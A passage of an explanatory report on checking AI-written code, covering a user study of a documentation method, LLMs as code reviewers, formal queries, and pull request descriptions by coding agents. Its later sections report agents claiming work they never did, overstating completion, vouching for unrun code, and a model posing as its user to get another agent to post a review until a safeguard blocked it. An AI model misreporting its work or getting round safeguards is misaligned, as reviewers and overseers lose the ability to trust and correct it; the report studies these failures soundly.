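### Eight people and eight tasks

The study with real users had eight participants, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They worked on six BigCodeBench tasks and two finance tasks, all of which GPT-5.4 got wrong on its first attempt. Each participant used every method for two tasks and never saw the same task twice. One programmer and one inexperienced person tried each combination of task and method, so each method had 16 attempts.

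Participants' final pass rate with VLP fell between the simulated results for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, which would mean 11 to 14 successes in 16 attempts. They used GPT-5.4, so they did worse than the simulated user with the same model. But they worked only on tasks the model had initially failed, while the simulated results include tasks it solved straight away. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that people answered the questions badly.

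VLP slowed people down most noticeably on short tasks, because GPT-5.4 generated so many questions. On the finance tasks and some of the harder BigCodeBench tasks, VLP came close to the best balance of time and correctness among the methods available. Faster methods produced fewer correct programs, and similarly accurate ones took longer.

Participants rated each method from 1 to 5 on five questions. They rated VLP highest for helping them find faults, understand the code and feel confident using it. They also found it less laborious than PInG and TiCoder. Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that confidence alone means little, but in this study the programs also improved.

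Sixteen attempts with each method are too few for precise comparisons. People with little programming experience made only eight of the sixteen, so it is hard to tell how someone like the shop manager would do. Every task started with a faulty program, so the study can't show how often an unnecessary question would lead someone to break a correct one. It also can't show how often people would approve a faulty program because no question came up.

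### Models as mismatch detectors

The quality of the questions depends on the model that chooses them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one. The models judged whether a program met the task's requirement by reading both, without running the program. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, while others also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and a repair.

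The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the share of faulty programs it accepted.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
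| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |

All three models rejected correct programs far more often than they accepted faulty ones, and asking them for explanations and repairs mostly made them stricter. An automatic reviewer that rejects a quarter of correct programs would be very annoying, but this tendency is less harmful in VLP because a mistaken objection becomes a question the user can dismiss. Between a third and nearly half of VLP's questions led to no change, which fits this pattern.

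False acceptance is the more serious problem for VLP, because a mismatch the model misses produces no question. It was rare on HumanEval, but its rate depends on the model and the type of program. On QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known defects, the smaller model Mistral Small accepted up to 40% of the faulty programs.

Jin and Chen also examined 4,190 explanations that models generated when they rejected correct programs. In 48% of them, the stated reason was faulty logic, often with no example to check. Another 14% included a requirement that wasn't in the task. With VLP, an invented requirement could reach the manager as a reasonable-sounding question, such as whether the program should also email the customers it removes. A manager inclined to agree might approve a feature they never wanted.

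Even when the models correctly rejected a faulty program, they often misidentified the cause. On each benchmark, at least 91% of their explanations described the symptoms correctly, but only 38% to 75% identified the right type of bug. One program was supposed to count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reached 0, but its loop stopped at 12. A model correctly predicted that the results would be wrong but described the fault as missing logic rather than a wrong value. VLP bases its questions on the type of mismatch, so misidentifying the type could produce a question that doesn't help the user.

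Models identified missing logic most reliably, with 81% of explanations correct. For unwanted extra logic, 55% of explanations named the wrong type. A model that tends to report missing logic, as in the digit-counting program, would score well on programs where logic really is missing, so the 81% may overstate how much models can help with missing steps, which people have particular trouble with.

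Running the code can reduce unnecessary objections. Jin and Chen had each model repair the program it had rejected, then ran the original and the repaired version on the same tests. If the original passed and the repair changed nothing or made it worse, they reversed the rejection. This lowered the average share of correct HumanEval programs that the five models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased false acceptance for most models. Some of the tests were the benchmark's own, which correct programs pass by design. The shop manager has no such tests, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

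These models are older than GPT-5.4, and they had to judge a whole program at once. VLP gives its model smaller comparisons and a list of things to look for. VLP's results are therefore a better guide to current performance. With perfect answers from the simulated user, GPT-5.4 failed 12 of the 148 hard tasks and DeepSeek failed 50. Undetected mismatches can therefore have caused test failures on at most 12 tasks for GPT-5.4.

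Finance may be harder. *MintEval* (2026), a benchmark for trading programs, gives the example of a trailing stop, an order to sell when the price falls a certain distance below its highest point since the purchase. Suppose the distance is 10% and the price falls 5% a day from 100. A correct program sells on the third day, when the price drops below 90. A faulty one measures the 10% from each day's new price, so it never sells. According to *MintEval*, a model that only reads the code cannot observe this error. That claim may be too strong, since the code determines where the stop goes, but the error is easy to miss without running the program.

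### Lines without a question

Yuan and colleagues intend users to review only a small part of the documentation. This saves a lot of reading, but users may never see a mismatch in an unflagged line. With DeepSeek, VLP generated about one question for every 19 lines of finance code.

Adding flags to the introduction's calculation shows what this changes. Suppose that 80% of mismatches are visible in the documentation, that the model flags 80% of those, and that the user answers 90% of the questions about them correctly (again, all invented numbers). Then

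0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576

and the user catches about 58% of mismatches, compared with 34% in the original calculation. But a user who reads only the flagged lines can never catch more than 64%, however careful they are. Someone checking an important program should therefore read the other lines too.

The missed lines may not be random, because Richter and Papadakis found that models often repeat the same misreading of a request. A model that misreads a request and writes a program to remove people who have never bought anything may therefore generate no question about removing them. Using a different model to look for mismatches might help, but different models can share assumptions.

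Yuan and colleagues did not separately test whether the documentation is faithful. They argue that fixed rules enforce most of the translation, and that the model that describes library calls works from the official descriptions. This argument is convincing for a loop or a comparison. If a number in the code changes from 180 to 365, the English must change too, so VLP avoids the kind of error GPT-4 made when it summarised a likely program instead of the actual one.

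The argument is weaker for library calls, because a model can still choose a misleading phrase. All the bugs that did not show in Yuan and colleagues' earlier translations involved library functions. The check during repair may catch some such bugs, but a model does that check too.

The rules also copy variable names from the code, so a misleading name would reach the documentation unchanged and could mislead both the user and the model that looks for mismatches. Researchers could test the translation with mutations, as Khatib and colleagues tested summaries, and concentrate on library calls and names.

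### Failures that remained

VLP still failed on 6.5% to 33.8% of BigCodeBench tasks. Many of these failures involved details that weren't in the request. In task 306, the user wants to delete JavaScript files with "jquery" in their names and record the deleted files in a log. The test also requires a particular Python logging function. VLP had no reason to ask about that function, and a real user probably wouldn't care which one the program used, so failures like this are due more to the benchmark than to the review.

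Other failures happened after the mismatch had been found and the simulated user had answered correctly. In some cases, the model needed to change several distant parts of the program together and failed to do so.

The finance programs were difficult mainly because they required specialist knowledge. The models missed problems such as look-ahead bias (using information from the future) and misaligned time periods. Even when the simulated user gave the right correction, the models, especially DeepSeek, sometimes couldn't apply it. An expert who read every line might notice some of these problems, but VLP would not necessarily direct the expert to them.

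### Confirming a formal query instead

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) would rather not have people check a description of the code. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, they argue that a summary can seem reasonable and still contain subtle errors. With their system, Astrogator, the user instead confirms a precise statement of the task, and a computer checks the program against it. Astrogator works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers.

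Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and makes changes to others, the remote machines. A request to copy a file from one location to another is ambiguous because the file could start on either kind of machine. Councilman and colleagues gave such a request to six models. The researchers meant a file on the remote machine, but all six models treated it as being on the controller.

Astrogator's formal queries remove this ambiguity. For moving a file, one reads:

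`move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`

This looks like English but has only one meaning. The user doesn't need to know technical details, such as a software package's exact name on each operating system, because Astrogator looks them up in a prepared collection of facts.

A query can still leave choices open. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept and *S* the set of programs that satisfy the query. If the query is accurate but incomplete, then

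*U* ⊆ *S*

Every acceptable program satisfies the query, but so do some unacceptable ones. A computer can check whether a program satisfies the query, but only the user can decide whether it is acceptable. Astrogator therefore lists what the program does or assumes beyond the query, such as that a particular user account already exists, so that the user can review it. This list is generated documentation because it comes from the finished program, unlike the query, which comes from the request.

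Councilman and colleagues tested the automatic part on 1,260 programs that six models wrote for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 80% of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27% of all programs. However, 643 of the incorrect programs had invalid syntax or failed to run properly, so a user would have noticed many of them anyway.

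Unreviewed assumptions caused most of the false acceptances. Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked only under conditions that didn't hold in the test. Of the 70, 49 were for the task of copying a file on the remote machine. None of the 60 programs for that task was correct, and the accepted ones generally copied the file from the controller instead.

Astrogator can report assumptions like these, but nobody reviewed them in the experiment. If a user had rejected all 61 programs, 277 of the remaining 286 accepted programs (97%) would have been correct. But the user would have to understand why it matters that a file exists on the controller, and readers of other accurate descriptions have the same trouble recognizing what matters.

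Seven of the other false acceptances came from programs that did more than the query described. Some overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and others restarted the computer whether or not it needed restarting. Astrogator allows extra actions because many are harmless, such as creating a folder that the task needs. Most of the 57 correct programs that it rejected used a valid alternative to the single answer in its collection of facts, such as a different web address.

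The experiment did not test whether users can tell if a formal query matches their intent, which is the step that depends most on them. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries by hand. Someone who overlooks the word "remote" could approve the wrong query, and Astrogator would then check every program against that query. VLP, by contrast, has had a small test with real users, and it works with general Python programs. Councilman and colleagues expect their approach to suit specialised languages better. They think a formal query language for a language as broad as Python would almost certainly either limit what people could request or fill the queries with low-level details.

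## Pull request descriptions written by coding agents

In real software projects, the agent that wrote the code usually also describes it to the reviewer. It has the request, its plan and a record of what it tried, which a model shown only the finished code lacks. This information helps the agent explain why it made a change, but the agent can also report planned work as done. If the shop's agent planned a backup but never wrote one, its description may still mention it.

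*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests that five agents had submitted to public GitHub projects, looking for inconsistencies between description and code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) used the same collection and dated the agent-written requests in it to between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents' names are still in use, but the models behind them have changed several times since then.

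### Scoring a description without reading the code

Gong and colleagues gave each request three scores between 0 and 1. Scope (*s*ₛ) measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. File type (*s*f) measures whether the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests, really changed. Task type (*s*ₜ) measures whether its wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The total is

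*s* = 0.3*s*ₛ + 0.4*s*f + 0.3*s*ₜ

and they flagged every request that scored below 0.61.

Suppose an agent describes a change to the shop's program as "Adds a backup of removed customers, with tests", but the request contains no test files. With invented scores of 0.9 for scope, 0.2 for file type and 0.8 for task type, the total is

0.27 + 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.59

and the request is flagged. Now suppose the agent did add a test file, but the program still makes no backup. The file-type score rises to 1 and the total to 0.91, so the request passes although its main claim is false. The score can also penalise an accurate description for being short. A one-line description of a large change might get 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, for a total of 0.58.

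To check the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 descriptions by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The score's precision was 0.742 and its recall was 0.548. These figures correspond to correctly flagging 23 of the 42 misaligned descriptions and wrongly flagging eight others. With so few misaligned descriptions, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%. The researchers counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned for this calculation, so some of the eight false alarms may have been partly wrong.

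### What the descriptions got wrong

The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%.

| Agent | Requests | Flagged | Flagged requests accepted | Other requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
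| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The 1.7% is not the share of descriptions that contain a false statement. If the precision and recall held for the whole collection, about 550 requests (406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or 2.4%) would be misaligned. That estimate excludes descriptions that are only partly wrong. The researchers also picked the 600 to cover different agents, tasks and scores, so precision and recall may differ in the whole collection.

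To examine the errors more closely, Gong and colleagues labelled another 374 flagged pull requests, for a total of 974. They judged 432 of these descriptions partially or fully inconsistent with the code. Of the 432, 45.4% described changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text.

A description that claimed a nonexistent backup would hide a missing step from the shop manager, and one that understated the scope could hide the cancelled gift cards. The agents tended to make different errors. Of Copilot's inconsistent descriptions, 74.0% described changes that it hadn't made, while 52.8% of Cursor's understated the scope.

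These shares partly reflect how the researchers found the cases. They used the score to select 374 of the 974 requests, and it is good at detecting descriptions that mention tests when no test file changed. It cannot detect a description that gives the cut-off as 12 months when the code uses 180 days, so such errors are probably more common than the sample suggests.

### Why rejection doesn't show that reviewers noticed

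Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The data can't show whether reviewers caught most of the false descriptions.

Most of the gap comes from Copilot, for which projects accepted only 8 of 234 flagged requests. For the other four agents together, projects accepted 107 of 172 flagged requests (62%) and about 82% of the rest. Excluding Copilot thus narrows the gap from 52 to about 20 percentage points, and among these four agents it is statistically significant only for Codex.

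Some of the rejected requests were probably empty or unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first whether a request contains any changes, then look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" or "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer can close such a request without comparing its description with any code.

The study is also observational. An agent that fails at a task may produce both bad code and a bad description, and the maintainer may reject the request because of the code. Gong and colleagues found that flagged requests fared worse even after adjusting for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but they didn't adjust for whether the code worked. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a study that sorted 306 unmerged agent requests by the reason they weren't merged. Most of the 14 reasons had nothing to do with whether anyone had verified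 the code. Another study, cited in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026), found that failed agent requests tend to touch more files and fail automated checks more often.

The flagged requests received fewer reviews (0.42 on average, compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, compared with 0.64), whereas disputes over false descriptions would probably have led to more discussion. The flagged requests that projects accepted took longer to merge, at 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. Gong and colleagues regard the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but this is elapsed time before the merge, and a request can spend most of it waiting for someone to open it.

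### The 115 flagged requests that projects merged

The 115 accepted requests also can't all be counted as false acceptances, because some of the flags may have been false alarms. If a quarter were, as in the labelled sample, about 105 of the 406 requests had descriptions that were at least partially aligned. If projects accepted 80% of those, the usual rate, they would account for 84 of the 115 acceptances. The remaining 31 would be roughly 10% of the approximately 301 requests with misaligned descriptions. This is only an illustration, and the result changes a lot if the precision was higher than in the sample.

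A maintainer may also knowingly accept good code with a poor description, or never read the description. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites repository research in which many pull requests from agents received no human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of one financial technology startup, found in the records of agent sessions that agents had themselves issued commands to approve and merge pull requests. The records don't show who decided that the agents should do this.

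Even a review under a person's name may come from an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a session in which a user typed only "post". Posing as the user, Fable 5.1 told a second agent to post a pull request review and claimed to have written the comments personally. A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

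Reviewers report being wary of code from agents. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. When some uncertainty remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written request, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

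These are accounts of what people think they do. The practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study also believed they had reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't show it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which an AI label had no clear effect on which code revisions people accepted, but more complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

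Some maintainers want a person to write the description. According to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, one coding-agent project asks contributors to explain changes in their own words instead of submitting long AI-generated text. This could at least show that the contributor understands the change.

### Similar wording is not evidence of truth

Two other studies from January 2026 measured how closely descriptions resemble the work they describe. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with the changed lines of code in 24,014 agent requests and 5,081 human ones. Pham and Ghaleb used samples of 647 agent and 571 human requests, and also examined commit messages, the short notes saved with each step of the work. A score of 1 means maximum similarity.

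| Study | What it compared | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Description and code, by shared words | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Description and code, by meaning | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Commit message and a message that a model wrote from the code | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Description and commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

(The first two rows give averages and the last two give medians. Ogenrwot and Businge also used a second measure of meaning, on which agents scored 0.94 and humans 0.93.)

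Pham and Ghaleb compared pull request descriptions with commit messages, not with the code, so their results may not conflict with the other study's, even though agents come out slightly ahead in one and slightly behind in the other. If an agent writes "add backup" in both the description and the commit message, the two texts match whether or not a backup exists. Pham and Ghaleb reasonably conclude from their data that agents describe single steps well and are worse at summarising a whole request, but this is little evidence of whether the descriptions are true.

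Ogenrwot and Businge did use the code, but only from merged pull requests. The same restriction would remove 72% of the flagged pull requests in Gong and colleagues' data.

A false statement can score very high on similarity. Both studies calculate it with the cosine, which for two lists of numbers *a* and *b* is

cosine = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

In the simplest version, each list counts how often each word occurs. If 180 is changed to 365 in the sentence "Remove customers whose last purchase was more than 180 days ago", the two sentences still share ten of their eleven words. Their cosine is therefore 10/11, or 0.91, although one of them is wrong about the program. "Deletes accounts with no order in the past six months" is roughly true of the 180-day version but shares no words with the 180-day sentence, so their cosine is 0.

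Measures of meaning, like the one Ponnusamy used, handle the paraphrase better but can still miss a wrong cut-off. The scores also vary little. Half of all agent descriptions scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the measure that averaged 0.94.

Gong and colleagues tested a meaning-based similarity measure on the 600 labelled descriptions. Its precision of 0.083 and recall of 0.786 correspond to flagging 397 descriptions to find 33 of the 42 misaligned ones. Picking 397 at random would have found about 28. Gong and colleagues used a different model from the other two studies, so the result doesn't transfer exactly, but it is a good reason not to treat high similarity as accuracy. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture whether a description is factually correct.

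### Agents' reports on their own work

Checking individual claims gives less reassuring results. Yang and colleagues compared each claim in a sample of 435 reports with the records of the agent's session. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and at least three in 57 reports. The published accuracy figures for their detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful.

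The 37% is so much higher than Gong and colleagues' 1.7% mainly because the studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if it had even one bad claim, including claims that went beyond the evidence without being clearly false. Their reports also came from conversations with users, not only from pull requests. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a current agent's pull request description would mislead a reviewer.

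Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. Another agent reported that a fix was in a pull request merged over an hour before the fix existed.

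A third agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect there. A reviewer who checked the changed line would have found the edit the agent described. But the agent's claim about what the user would see was false, and a non-programmer would rely on that claim.

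After a user objected, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The researchers included only cases in which someone had noticed the false claim, so their data don't measure how often users overlook one.

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

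### Honesty tests in system cards

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the models, includes a test close to a reviewer's situation. Anthropic gave each model the record of a coding session with obvious failures, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody had approved. The model then had to summarise the work as if it had done it, either as a status report or as a pull request description. Some requests were leading and congratulated the model on a great job. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it didn't volunteer the failures.

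Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, lists the card's rates as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and much better than the other versions it tested.

This is a large improvement, but the percentages don't apply to everyday work. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user, which probably raises the rates. It also notes that the sessions were shorter than similar failures in real use, and a failure may be easier to leave out of a summary of a long session. A summary can also pass this test and still be wrong about what the code does, since the test covers only whether the model admits obvious failures.

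The same card shows how an accurate report can make a fault look intentional. In one test, two of 42 user records had no age, and an existing script counted the missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and told the user. Mythos 5 left it alone and called the zeros a "convention", although it warned that they lowered the results and offered to change them. A hurried reader might take "convention" to mean that somebody had chosen the zeros on purpose.

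Models don't always report a problem, even when explicitly told to. When Anthropic exposed models to leaked answers during a task and asked them to report the leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of cases.

Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed a task less often than previous models. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to make knowingly false statements if the harm seems low. The contents of the September card don't list the coding-summary test, so it is hard to tell whether the low rates from June have lasted.
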